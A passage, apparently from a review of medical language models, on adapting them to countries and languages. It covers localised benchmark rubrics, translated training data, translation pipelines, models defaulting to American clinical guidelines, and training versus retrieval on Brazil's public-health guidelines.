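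The most important of these criteria, worth nine points, required Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of the 54 answers from the 18 models met it. When the criterion was changed to require 119, 48 answers met it, and the other six recommended an ambulance or an emergency department without giving the number. The change of emergency number explains only part of the increase, because the translated rubric also deducted points from answers that did not advise the user to take aspirin.

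Hisada and colleagues chose this case because the change is easy to explain. Its effect is much larger than average. Across all 44 cases with identical conversations, changing the rubric raised scores by only 0.018, too little to distinguish from no change.

### Why the ranking hardly changed

The order of the models also stayed similar, with a Kendall's tau of 0.817. This statistic is the number of pairs of models that kept their order minus the number that swapped, divided by the total number of pairs. The 18 models form 153 pairs, of which 139 kept their order and 14 swapped, and (139 − 14)/153 is 0.817. Identical rankings would give 1, and completely reversed ones −1.

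The ranking of models can stay the same even when many verdicts are wrong, because a faulty criterion often affects all models alike. No answer to the chest-pain question gave Brazilian numbers, so all 18 models lost the same nine points and their order did not change. Errors can also cancel out within a case, as when an answer unfairly loses points on one criterion and unfairly keeps them on another. A ranking can therefore help a hospital draw up a shortlist, but it is poor evidence that a model's advice is right for the country.

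The few swaps can also affect which model scores higher. Under the translated rubric, Weblab-MedLLM, a model with further training on Japanese medical material, scored 0.517 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol scored 0.497. In the localised version, the scores were 0.510 and 0.574. With only 79 consultations, neither difference is very precise, but a hospital choosing between a local and a general model could have reached opposite conclusions from the two tests.

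A translated rubric could do more harm in training than in testing. Developers increasingly use rubrics to set rewards in reinforcement learning. Training a Japanese model with the translated chest-pain rubric would reward it for telling heart-attack patients to call a Brazilian telephone number.

Some verdicts changed because the localisation also repaired faults in HealthBench itself, rather than because of differences between countries. Roughly a third of the problems the reviewers flagged came from the original criteria. In a case about postpartum depression, the same advice to skip or split antidepressant doses could both earn seven points and lose ten. Another criterion took off eight points for telling a user what to do while waiting for the ambulance, although such advice is desirable, and one broke off mid-sentence. The translation reproduced all these faults.

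The researchers tried to separate the two effects by having language models classify the reason for each change. They found 335 criteria that clearly concerned Japan, 58 general improvements and 231 changes of wording; another 148 were disputed. On the Japan-specific criteria that carry penalties, answers incurred penalties 7.1 percentage points less often under the localised rubric. Changes of wording made almost no difference to the share of criteria met. Much of the benefit therefore comes from adapting the test to Japan, although the 17.7% figure also includes some general improvements.

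The exact figures also depend on the translation program and the automated grader. A different translation program might have produced a better or worse baseline. Doctors had checked the grader on the localised version, but on the translated version they had checked it only for the criteria the two versions shared.

### Translated training data

English has large collections of medical questions and most other languages have few, so developers often translate the English ones. *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025) translated questions into Italian and Spanish. *Labadain-MedQA* (2026), a dataset in Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste, had far fewer resources to draw on. Its developers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash ten sample translations, ran a second pass to correct the spelling, and inspected up to 50 documents by hand to improve their instructions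 to the model.

In *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English–Swedish Medical Question Answering*, Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether translated training data works. They took ten English collections of multiple-choice questions, including American licensing questions and Indian medical entrance examinations, and translated both the training and test questions into Swedish.

The team did most of its checking on the test. After GPT-5.4 had translated the 10,363 questions, models from three other families searched for errors and compared the terms with Swedish sources, such as the national drug register. A proposed repair had to win a vote of ten judgements, and the judges did not know which version was new. The process left 67.2% of the questions unchanged. It could not settle 624 questions, and the team excluded these and six others from the results in both languages.

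The team then had Claude Opus 5.5, which had not been involved in the process, review a sample of the repairs. Model-written repairs improved a question about four times as often as they made it worse. But the sample was small, and the true share of damaged questions could have been as high as 17%, above the team's 10% limit, so the team kept only repairs made by fixed rules, such as inserting Swedish drug names and missing units. Some errors the process had found are still in the test, but they probably do not affect the language comparison much, because larger open models lost 3.6 points in Swedish on questions with a model-written repair and 3.4 points on clean ones.

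Language models made all of these judgements. Swedish-speaking clinicians were still conducting a review when the study appeared, so the Swedish translations do not yet have the human check that *HealMed* had. The training questions were checked even less. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, translated them and flagged doubtful ones, which the team removed.

On the finished test, models that wrote out their reasoning before answering scored at most 2.7 points lower in Swedish, while a three-billion-parameter model that answered without reasoning scored 12.4 points lower. A clinic could run small models on a laptop, so the team tried to improve two of them using the translated questions.

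It compared two kinds of fine-tuning. One trained the model on each question with only the correct option, and the other used worked solutions written by two larger models. The team kept up to five solutions per question, all of which had to end in the correct answer. The table gives the results for LFM2.5-1.2B, a general model with 1.2 billion parameters.

| Training material | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Swedish |
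|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 23.5% |
| Correct options only, both languages | 33.2% | 30.7% |
| Worked solutions, English questions | 49.0% | 14.5% |
| Worked solutions, Swedish questions | 50.1% | 49.8% |
| Worked solutions, both languages | 50.5% | 52.0% |

Random guessing would score about 21%, so the model's initial performance in Swedish was close to chance. Training on the correct options alone added about seven points. Training on worked solutions in both languages added 28.5 points, bringing the score to 52.0%. The worked solutions also provided about four times as many training examples, so part of their advantage may come from the amount of data.

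After training on English questions alone, the model's score fell to 14.5% because, more than half of the time, its reasoning on a Swedish question reached the length limit before it gave an answer. When asked to answer directly, the same model got 27.8% right. The translated questions therefore taught the model to finish its reasoning on Swedish questions, in addition to any medicine it learned from them.

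EuroLLM-1.7B, whose pretraining data included Swedish, had less of this problem. English worked solutions raised its Swedish accuracy from 23.5% to 39.4%, and Swedish ones to 44.5%. Builders need translated data less if their base model was pretrained on the target language, though it still helps.

The Swedish worked solutions were only partly in Swedish because GPT-OSS-120B reasoned in English even when the question was in Swedish. The small models learned to do the same. When the team rewrote the reasoning in Swedish, LFM2.5-1.2B answered 44.3% of Swedish questions correctly, compared with 49.8% with English reasoning. The two training runs differed in other ways, so this is not firm evidence that English reasoning is better. Reasoning in English is common, though. *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* found that three medical models do so whatever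 the language of the question, unless instructed otherwise. Doctors who want to check the reasoning behind an answer would have to read it in English.

In the Swedish study, the model was trained on translated questions and tested on translated questions, so it may have improved only at translated Swedish. Molavi and colleagues therefore also used two sets of questions written in Swedish, from the licensing test for doctors trained outside the European Economic Area. After training in both languages, LFM2.5-1.2B rose from 21.3% to 64.8% on the larger set (3,172 questions) and from 22.6% to 54.1% on the smaller one (159 questions). These gains are at least as large as those on the translated test, which largely answers the concern. However, both sets are public and the team did not search the training data for similar questions, so some of the improvement could come from contamination, meaning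 test questions in a model's training data.

The model is still far from safe to consult. On the 840 hardest questions, its Swedish accuracy rose only from 21.3% to 21.9%. It roughly matched GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning, but GPT-OSS-20B reached 63.7% with reasoning. The model also can have learned only a limited amount about Sweden, because about 85% of its training examples came from the Indian entrance examinations. Translating them added Swedish vocabulary but no Swedish guidelines.

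### Translating live questions and answers

Studies from 2026 disagree on how well it works to translate each question into a stronger language and the answer back.

*Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot tested in India that searches a collection of guidelines before GPT-4-Turbo writes an answer. The team had 781 real questions from pregnant women and new mothers in English, Hindi and Assamese. The questions were often short and mixed two languages. The team compared translating each question into English before the search with searching in the original words.

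Translating the questions into English first made the answers slightly worse. On a scale from 1 (best) to 3, an automated grader gave answers to translated questions 1.65 for correctness, against 1.60 for answers to the original wording. The scores were 1.95 and 1.87 for completeness, and 1.28 and 1.24 for flagging emergencies. Some of the questions were already in English, which hides part of the effect. However, according to the grader, translation improved how well the retrieved passages matched the question, and the language of the reply fitted slightly better.

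Jha and colleagues worried that translation could change how a woman describes a symptom or how severe it sounds, so they search with her original wording and use English afterwards, when a second program sorts the passages by relevance. The emergency check also uses English. It first applies fixed rules to look for explicit danger signals, then compares an English translation with known warning signs.

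*Language-dependent diagnostic safety of medical AI systems*, a study from May 2026, reports better results from translation. It covered English, Chinese, Malay, Thai and Persian, and compared answering in the patient's language, reasoning in English, and translating through another language and back. Performance fell in the languages with less digital text, and translation consistently restored it.

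Physicians in the study also reviewed 150 medical records that models had produced from 50 dialogues, and here translation brought no such benefit. The physicians had to edit 98.7% of the records. On a measure of how much the records were changed, those produced directly in Chinese scored 51.0%, those produced through English 50.7%, and those produced through Thai 59.0%. Most of the editing was evidently needed with or without translation, but going through a weaker language added to it.

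A system can also keep both versions of the question. In *Med-CoReasoner* (2026), the model reasons independently about the original and an English translation, then extracts the medical concepts from both lines of reasoning, combines them and writes an answer in the local language. If the translation drops a detail, the original may still supply it. This takes more computing and adds a step in which the model has to choose between conflicting conclusions.

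More researchers have studied translation from English into the patient's language, because hospitals already need it for discharge instructions. The results depend strongly on the language. According to the review *Beyond translation*, Kong and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate rendered more than 90% of sentences without an important error in Spanish and Chinese. In Russian, the figures were about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate, and up to 6% of the instruction sheets contained potentially harmful errors. Even at 89% per sentence, a ten-sentence sheet has only a 31% chance of containing no important error, if errors occur independently.

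An earlier study cited in *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* also found that machine translations of discharge instructions were comparable to professional ones in Spanish and Portuguese but contained significantly more clinically important errors in Haitian Creole. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, a small pilot study, judged Claude Sonnet's translations clinically acceptable, but reviewers flagged one because its vocabulary did not suit every Spanish-speaking country. The study suggests telling the model the patient's nationality or dialect.

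Translating a patient's question into English could also cause the kind of error found in Hong Kong, where chatbots asked in English sometimes recommended services that do not operate there. The Indian chatbot is partly protected against this because it searches documents chosen for maternal care in India, whatever the language of the question.

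## Whose clinical guidelines does a model follow?

For a suspected stroke from a blocked artery, France's national health authority recommends an MRI scan of the brain, the most sensitive test, while the American College of Radiology recommends a CT scan without contrast, which is easier to obtain. Bazerbachi (2026) uses this example in *Le centrisme américain dans la capacité des grands modèles de langage*, a medical thesis from Lille, to show that guidelines from two countries are not interchangeable. A language model that recommends CT to a doctor in Lille is giving a non-standard answer, even if its French is perfect.

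### Why guidelines differ

According to Bazerbachi, French doctors usually need an MRI to confirm a stroke before they start treatment. American doctors mainly need to rule out other causes, especially bleeding, before they give a drug that dissolves clots, and they can use whichever scanner is available first.

Cost and equipment also matter. In France, an MRI costs about €250 to €300 and can take more than half an hour, while a CT scan costs about €100 and is quick but exposes the patient to radiation. Two countries can agree on these facts and still choose different scans. Hospitals then arrange their staff, scanners and treatment times around their country's choice, so a doctor who follows a model's advice to order the other scan may delay the whole care pathway.

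Some differences are legal. French law requires a confirmatory test before doctors can declare a patient brain-dead, even if the clinical examination has already established the diagnosis. In the United States, doctors need the test only if the examination cannot establish the diagnosis. The accepted tests differ too. A model that follows American guidelines in a French hospital could leave out a step that the law requires.

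Other differences are smaller. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) compares guidelines on osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones. Both the American guideline and the one for German-speaking countries aim to find patients at high risk of a fracture. The American one combines bone density with a risk calculator that uses about ten variables, whereas the German-language one uses a tool with about 50 variables in addition to bone density, age and sex. Most patients would probably get the same advice from both, but a patient near the threshold for treatment might not.

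### Thirty conflicts and three models

Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, tested which guideline models follow when two conflict. They wrote 30 short fictional cases about imaging of the brain and nervous system. In each, an American guideline differed from one from France, Britain, Canada or a European society on whether, when or how to scan, or which scan to use. They gave the cases to OpenAI's o3, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral, and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Two neuroradiologists, one still in training, compared the answers with the guidelines and agreed on 93% of their ratings.

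The models first received only the case and the question. In a second round, the prompt also named the guideline to use. The researchers then tried two remedies, enabling web search and attaching the full guideline as a PDF. The table shows the number of answers out of 30.

| Test | o3 | DeepSeek R1 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guideline named, English: chose the US option | 27 | 27 | 27 |
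| No guideline named, French: chose the US option | 26 | 25 | 24 |
| US guideline named: correct | 23 | 26 | 24 |
| Non-US guideline named: correct | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| Non-US guideline named, with web search: correct | 24 | 15 | 19 |
| Non-US guideline named, with the document: correct | 27 | 26 | 24 |

The preference for the American option in the first row is a default and not necessarily an error, because the prompt did not say where the patient was. Writing the prompts in French hardly changed this preference, even though it made an American hospital much less likely. French was an imperfect clue to the patient's location, since some of the cases compared American advice with British or Canadian advice.

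The results with a named guideline are more serious because the models had a clear instruction. They were right in 77% to 87% of cases when the named guideline was American, and in 30% to 37% when it was not. Naming a non-American guideline did help somewhat, as 9 to 11 of the 30 answers matched it, compared with at most 3 that could have matched without the instruction. But a French doctor who asked for the French recommendation by name would still have received something else about two times in three.

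MedGemma 1.5, a medical model from Google with four billion parameters, did no better. It chose the American option in 19 of the 30 English cases and the other option in none. Its remaining answers matched neither guideline. When told in English to follow a named guideline, it was right in 15 American cases and one non-American case. It is more than a hundred times smaller than DeepSeek R1, so its low scores may have more to do with size than with its medical training, but that training did not remove the American preference.

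Bazerbachi and colleagues attribute the preference mainly to the training data. About 93% of the text used to train an earlier GPT model was in English, and American sources dominate the English medical literature. Other countries' guidelines also draw heavily on American research. In a study they cite of 77 lung cancer guidelines, American research made up 30.6% of the citations, and no other country reached 15%, even in its own guidelines. People who rate answers during training may strengthen the preference if they judge by American standards. This explanation is an inference, because the companies do not disclose their training data, but it fits the finding that French and Chinese models had the same preference as an American one.

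The researchers chose cases in which guidelines conflict, so the 90% figure does not describe everyday questions, on which most countries agree. The results are also imprecise because there were only 30 cases. A score of 9 correct out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from 17% to 48%. The gap between American and other guidelines is too large to be due to chance, but the three main models date from early 2025 or before.

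### Giving the model the right guideline

Attaching the guideline document raised accuracy on non-American guidelines to between 80% and 90%. Web search helped less, and its results varied more, from 50% for DeepSeek to 80% for o3. Part of both gains may be due to the researchers' switch from the companies' programming interfaces, which they used for the original test, to the public chat websites, where the same model can behave differently. Attaching the document helps only a doctor who already knows which guideline applies and has a copy.

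The closest thing to a retest on newer models is *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026). The team, mostly from Google, used BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors that has American and international editions. A model compared the two editions on 82 topics and turned the points where their advice differed into 731 pairs of cases. Seven of Google's smaller Gemini models, up to Gemini 3.8 Flash, then wrote a plan for each case, with the region stated in the prompt. An automated grader scored each plan from one to four, and only a four counted as following the guidance.

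The models still did better on the American versions, by 11.1 percentage points on average. Web search raised the international scores by 4.2 points and left the American ones almost unchanged. Supplying the correct edition raised the international scores by 18.9 points, from about 58% to 77.0%. The American average with the correct edition was 82.4%, so about half of the gap remained.

These percentages are not comparable with the French ones, because a full plan can lose marks for details unrelated to the conflict. They show that the problem persists in models from 2026, even when they have information identifying the region. Some of the international answers applied typically American criteria for diagnosis or treatment but used British terms, such as 999 for an ambulance or Hartmann's solution for an intravenous fluid, which makes these answers harder to catch than ones with the wrong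 telephone number.

When the models in the experiment received the other region's edition of the guidelines, their scores fell sharply, below what they achieved with no document. Out-of-date editions had the same effect in a separate test of 630 cases in which the American guidance had recently changed. A model that readily follows the document it is given will also follow the wrong one, so a hospital has to control which guidelines are in its collection and remove old versions.

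The model also needs the right document. On a larger set of American cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash could pick up to five titles from a catalogue of 354. It found the relevant one in 97.3% of treatment cases, where the disease was usually known or suspected, but in only 56.1% of cases where it still had to work out the diagnosis. Short extracts worked better than full documents for every model, probably because a full guideline contains advice for many other kinds of patients. With the right extract, Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the guidance in 96.2% of cases.

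Bergamaschi and colleagues used Gemini models to write the cases, answer them and grade the answers, which could favour some kinds of answer. Physicians checked the grader on general cases but not on the regional ones. The international edition blends British, European, American and other guidance, so the results do not establish how well a model follows any one country's guidelines, especially those of a poorer country. The next section compares retrieval with training a model on local guidelines.

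### Recognising, naming and following a guideline

A model can fail to follow a guideline because it never learned the guideline or because it does not use what it learned. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two causes in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*. Their benchmark, CPGBench, contains 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines that nine countries or regions and two international organisations published between 2015 and August 2025.

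For each recommendation, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a conversation in which a doctor applies it to a patient. In the first test, the tested model read the whole conversation, listed any guideline recommendations it found and named their source documents. In the second, the conversation stopped just before the doctor gave the advice, and the tested model wrote the next reply. GPT-4o judged whether that reply contained the recommendation. The table shows five of the eight models.

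| Model | Recognised the recommendation | Named the guideline | Followed the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 71.1% | 4.8% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

Across eight models, recognition ranged from 71% to 90%, naming from 4% to 30% and following from 22% to 63%. The models ranked differently on each measure. Baichuan-M2, a Chinese medical model, recognised fewer recommendations than GPT-4o but followed more. On 6,632 recommendations where a mistake could cause severe harm within hours or days, every model recognised a larger share than on the full set but followed a smaller share.

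The three tasks make different demands. To recognise a recommendation, a model only has to identify it in a text, and it may manage this from the wording alone, without having seen the guideline. To name the source, it has to recall an exact title, which appears in far fewer texts than the advice. To follow the recommendation, it has to pick out the relevant facts about the patient and produce the advice unprompted.

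A model's advice can match a guideline published after the model's release. Tan and colleagues examined 20 such cases with GPT-4o. Some of the new guidelines repeated older advice, such as yearly flu vaccination, and some required little more than tact. In one case, the grader was too lenient, accepting a general mention of immunotherapy where the guideline recommended a particular drug. Doctors therefore cannot treat a correct answer as evidence that the model has learned the current guideline, and they should check any guideline title it cites.

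The low rates of following recommendations may reflect omissions as well as wrong advice, because a reply scored zero whether it contradicted the recommendation or left it out. A model might have left it out because it asked the patient another question first. The line between following and not following a recommendation is also unclear. When people scored a sample of the replies, they gave about 44% of them half marks, while GPT-4o could only give zero or one.

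American and British guidelines had some advantage, but mainly in how often models named them as sources. Most models named guidelines from the United States, Britain and the World Health Organization (WHO) more often than others. GPT-5 was the best at naming guidelines from most places, but three Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen models, beat it on those from mainland China. Four models never correctly named a guideline from a small European society for digestive disorders. For every country and organisation, each model recognised more recommendations than it followed.

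These comparisons are weak evidence about bias towards one country. CPGBench does not select recommendations on which countries disagree, so a model can follow a German guideline by giving advice that is also standard in the United States. The mix of subjects also differs between sources. Preventive medicine, in which the models did best at following guidelines, makes up 45% of the WHO's recommendations, while most of the Australian ones concern internal medicine. Japan, Taiwan and Hong Kong together supply less than 4% of the total. The 56 clinicians who checked the quality of the conversations all held Chinese licences and worked from Chinese translations, so they were not in a position to judge whether a conversation fitted German or Canadian practice.

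### Language is a poor guide to the country

A model that knows several countries' guidelines still has to work out which country's apply. Without other information, it can only go by the language of the question, which Bui and colleagues point out is a weak guide to the country. A question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Mexico or a patient in Buenos Aires. Even when the country is stated, the model may not follow that country's guidelines. In a study they summarise, ChatGPT did not reliably match its advice on bowel cancer screening to the country.

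The researchers also asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States, 170 of them in medicine, whether a model should give the same answer in every language or adapt its answer to each language's culture. Among the medical professionals, 65% in Germany and 53% in Spain preferred the same answer, compared with 43% in the United States. Only the German result differed clearly from an even split.

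Neither of the two principles offered in the survey quite fits the stroke example. A doctor could reasonably want one answer for a patient in Lille and another for a patient in Boston, whether the question is in French or English. For guidelines, the place of treatment matters more than the language, and a hospital can set its location in the system so that users don't have to type it.

Tests can also reward advice meant for the wrong country. Bui and colleagues describe a chatbot that gave Indian women advice on sexual and reproductive health in local languages. Some locally appropriate answers lost marks under the HealthBench rubrics. One lost marks because its dietary advice did not match a list of fish sold in the United States, and another because its breastfeeding advice left out American federal law. Japanese doctors removed the same kinds of fault when they localised HealthBench.

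### Traditional medicine

Researchers have also looked for a broader preference for Western medicine in models. For *Africa Health Check*, Nimo, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 100 herbal remedies from ten African countries. They write that roughly 80% of people there rely on such remedies for primary care. They kept only remedies for which they found published evidence of results and safety comparable to a standard drug's.

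In one test, researchers gave three small medical models a description of a patient in an African country, followed by either a herbal remedy or a drug, and recorded which treatment each model assigned the higher probability. Without examples or further instructions, the models favoured the drug in about 73% to 80% of cases, where 50% would mean no preference. Giving BioMistral-7B an explicit role lowered its figure from 73% to 63%, but a similar instruction strengthened UltraMedical-8B's preference for the drug.

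Five models took a multiple-choice test in which each question offered two herbs and two Western drugs, and one of the herbs was correct. When the models saw only the options, most chose herbs and drugs about equally often, though one large model chose herbs 79% of the time. With the full question, all five chose mostly herbs. But the question asked which "traditional medicinal herbal plant" was most suitable, so choosing a herb only required reading the question. BioMistral-7B then chose the correct herb 49.5% of the time and the wrong one 48.7%, no better than picking between the two at random. A prompt can therefore lead a model to recommend local remedies without giving it any knowledge of them.

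A model's preference for the drug is also less clearly an error than a preference for an American guideline in France. The comparison assumes that both treatments work equally well, which Nimo and colleagues acknowledge may not always be true. Their paper opens with malaria in Nigeria, where an answer adapted to the country mentions bitter leaf, a common remedy. A model should account for the remedy because patients may be using it. But malaria can kill within days, and a model should not recommend a herb instead of an effective drug just because the herb is popular.

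### When a departure from the guideline is better care

Doctors do not always follow guidelines either. A European audit cited by Bazerbachi and colleagues found that between 58% and 86% of referrals for CT scans followed guidelines. Some of the other referrals were presumably mistakes, but departing from a guideline is sometimes right for the patient. *Position* (2026), a paper on treatment outcomes in medical AI, stresses that guidelines set general professional standards and do not describe the best treatment for each individual. They usually offer no alternative for patients who do not stick to their treatment, and doctors have to resolve conflicts between guidelines, new evidence and their own experience. A patient with several diseases may fall under several guidelines that cannot all be followed at once.

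A model's departure from local guidelines is clearly an error when it breaks the law, recommends a drug or service that patients cannot get, or disrupts a care pathway without benefiting the patient. It may be right when the patient has an unusual need, the recommended test is not available, or strong new evidence has made the guideline out of date. Bazerbachi and colleagues also cite preliminary results from clinics in Kenya, where support from a language model reduced errors even though its advice did not always follow local guidelines. Benefit to patients is a better measure than agreement with guidelines, but establishing it takes a trial, and local guidance is the safer default until one has been done.

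A model's final recommendation may not show why it departs from local guidelines. If a model recommends CT for a suspected stroke in Lille, the reason may be that the patient has a pacemaker that is unsafe in an MRI scanner, or that the model has defaulted to American practice. A builder can check this with pairs of cases that differ only in the pacemaker. A model that follows French guidance and applies the exception correctly will recommend MRI for the patient without the pacemaker and CT for the patient with it, while a model with an American default will recommend CT for both. Doctors using the system can check its reasoning more easily if it states the local recommendation first and then its reason for departing from it.

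## Does training on local medicine beat a general model?

A hospital that wants a model to follow its country's guidelines can train the model on them, have the model look them up for each question, or rely on the strongest available general model alone. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) compared these options using the official guidelines of Brazil's public health system, which covers more than 200 million people.

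### How the Brazilian team trained its model

The team collected all 178 guidelines available from the Ministry of Health in March 2026. The guidelines set out how to diagnose a disease, which drugs and doses to give and how to monitor the patient, and managers in the public system have to follow them. The median guideline is 117,000 characters long. The team cut each one off at 120,000 characters to fit the models that would process it. This removed about 38% of the text and left 5.4 million tokens.

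That is very little text for continual pretraining. The Japanese medical corpus of Aizawa and colleagues is almost 15,000 times as large. A model trained on only one sentence stating a dose may fail to recall that dose when a question is worded differently. The team therefore had other language models rewrite each guideline as a rephrased version, a Wikipedia-style article, and questions with worked answers. They used GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI and the Chinese model Qwen3-235B, and each model produced ten texts per guideline and format. The resulting 17,800 documents contain about 70 million tokens, 13 times as much text as the team started with.

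The team reserved 89 of the guidelines, half the total, for testing. The four models rephrased these and wrote articles about them, but wrote no questions and answers. The trained model had therefore read the content of the test guidelines without practising questions on them.

The base model was Qwen2.5-14B, a general model with 14 billion parameters. Continual pretraining made three passes over the synthetic text and updated all of the model's parameters.

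Reinforcement learning came next, using 890 short statements about the other 89 guidelines. GPT-5.2 had written them in pairs, one faithful to the guideline and the other with a changed detail, such as the dose or the interval between check-ups. The model wrote 16 answers to each statement, each giving its reasons and then a verdict of true or false. An answer earned a reward of 1 if the verdict was correct and the reasoning ran to at least 50 words, and 0 otherwise. The minimum length stopped the model from earning rewards with bare guesses, but counting words doesn't check whether the reasons are sound.

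The training method, group relative policy optimisation, compares each answer with the other answers to the same statement. In its standard form, an answer with reward r gets the value (r − m)/s, where m is the mean of the 16 rewards and s is their standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that statement.

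### What the training added

The team tested the model on 890 true-or-false statements and 445 open questions about the reserved guidelines. GPT-4.1 marked each open answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. The team calls the true-or-false test HealthBench-BR, but it is new and not a version of OpenAI's HealthBench.

| Model | True or false | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.4% | 27.9% |
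| Base model + reinforcement learning | 64.2% | 29.4% |
| Pretraining on text from one generator | 69.6% | 66.3% |
| Pretraining on text from four generators | 71.1% | 86.3% |
| Pretraining (four) + reinforcement learning | 83.9% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 78.5% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 80.0% |

The base model scored a little above the 50% expected from guessing on the true-or-false test. Scores on the open questions show that pretraining supplied most of the missing knowledge. Reinforcement learning added little on its own, presumably because the base model had hardly any knowledge of the guidelines to reason with. When applied after pretraining, it raised the true-or-false score by 12.8 points but barely changed the open-question score. The fully trained model scored about five points higher on both tests than Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best general model in the comparison.

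Abonizio and colleagues credit much of the gain to the variety of the four generators, which together raised the score on open questions by 20 points over a single one. But they also produced four times as many documents, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. The detail of the synthetic text probably matters too. When the base model rewrote the guidelines for its own training, it reached only 50.1% on the open questions. Its texts were less than half as long as the other generators', and the team suspects that they left out doses, monitoring intervals and criteria for treatment.

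### Looking up the guideline instead

The team also tried retrieval, giving the model the ten most relevant passages from the guidelines with each question. It compared keyword search with embedding search. Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight. Embedding search, which the Turkish project also used, looks for passages similar in meaning to the question.

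| Model with retrieval | True or false | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, keyword search | 90.0% | 58.2% |
| Base model, embedding search | 87.9% | 86.7% |
| Pretraining (four), keyword search | 73.9% | 88.3% |
| Pretraining (four), embedding search | 71.1% | 94.8% |
| Pretraining (four) + reinforcement learning, keyword search | 95.3% | 88.8% |
| Pretraining (four) + reinforcement learning, embedding search | 94.0% | 93.3% |

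With embedding search, the untrained model did slightly better on both tests than the fully trained model did from memory. Its lead on the open questions was only about six answers, which could easily be chance. Still, a hospital could have matched the trained model's results by building a search index. Keyword search was better than embedding search for checking statements, which usually contain the exact drug name or number, but much worse for open questions when the model was untrained.

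Training and retrieval worked best together. With embedding search, the fully trained model made about half as many errors as the untrained one (6.0% against 12.1% on the statements, and 6.7% against 13.3% on the open questions). Training may have given the model knowledge it could use when the search missed the right passage, or it may have helped the model interpret the passages. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

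The tests favour retrieval because each question concerns a specific point in a specific guideline. In a consultation, the doctor may not yet know which disease the patient has, and Bergamaschi and colleagues found that this makes the right document much harder to retrieve. A model that has learned the guidelines could do better in that situation, but the Brazilian team did not test this.

### Side effects of the training

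The pretrained model got worse at other tasks. On five tests unrelated to the new benchmarks, its average fell from 68.8% to 64.1%. The largest drop was in following instructions about answer format, from 79.7% to 69.3%. It also lost 4.5 points on questions from Brazilian residency examinations, which cover medicine more broadly. A model can therefore learn a country's guidelines but become slightly worse at the rest of medicine in that country. The published figures are for the model before reinforcement learning, so the final model may have lost more or less.

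The usual remedies did not help much. Training only small correction tables, as the Turkish developers did, is meant to protect what a model already knows, but here it made the average fall further, to 61.1%, and the model learned less about the guidelines. Making general web text half of the training material left the average at 64.3% and lowered the score on the open guideline questions by six points.

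Pretraining also made the model more likely to judge a statement true. Half of the statements were true, and the base model answered "true" 49.9% of the time, compared with 58.9% after pretraining. Abonizio and colleagues suggest that the synthetic text caused this because it mostly affirms things. Text made up largely of correct recommendations gives a model few examples of rejecting a wrong one.

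On a test with equal numbers of true and false statements, a model that answers "true" to a share p of them and has accuracy a accepts a share p − a + 0.5 of the false ones. Assuming that the published shares of "true" answers apply to the reserved statements, the base model accepted about 41% of the false ones and the pretrained model about 38%. Nearly all of the improvement from pretraining was in recognising true statements. Reinforcement learning, which gave the model false statements to reject, cut the share to about 19%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the general models, answered "true" 63.3% of the time and accepted about 34% of the false statements. For a doctor who asks a model to confirm a misremembered dose, the difference between 34% and 19% matters more than the 4.6-point gap in overall accuracy.

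Pretraining also lowered accuracy when the model was given passages found by keyword search. The untrained model judged 90.0% of statements correctly, but the pretrained model managed only 73.9% with the same passages. The team attributes this to the pretrained model partly overriding the passages with what it had learned. Reinforcement learning removed the problem and raised the score to 95.3%.

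Overriding the passages is probably not the whole explanation. On the open questions, the same pretrained model with embedding search achieved the best score, 94.8%, so it could evidently use the passages. It was weak only on verdicts, where its tendency to agree and weaker instruction-following could also have lowered its score. The distinction matters when a guideline changes, because a model that relies on its training over the text may keep recommending last year's dose after the hospital has replaced the document.

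### How fair the comparison was

The trained model had an advantage over the general ones because the test questions came from the same 178 guidelines as its training text. The general models had to answer from memory about documents they may have seen only in part, or not at all, during training. The test is a reasonable way to find out whether a model can absorb a fixed set of documents, but it is weaker evidence that the trained model is better at Brazilian medicine.

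The only competing system with access to outside text was Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results. It scored 70.5% on the statements and 77.3% on the open questions, not counting those for which it produced no summary. But it searches the whole web, while the team's retrieval searched only the official guidelines. The team did not test a leading general model with the same guideline search. Since retrieval raised the score of a 14-billion-parameter model without the extra training to about 88% on the statements, a much stronger model would probably have done at least as well.

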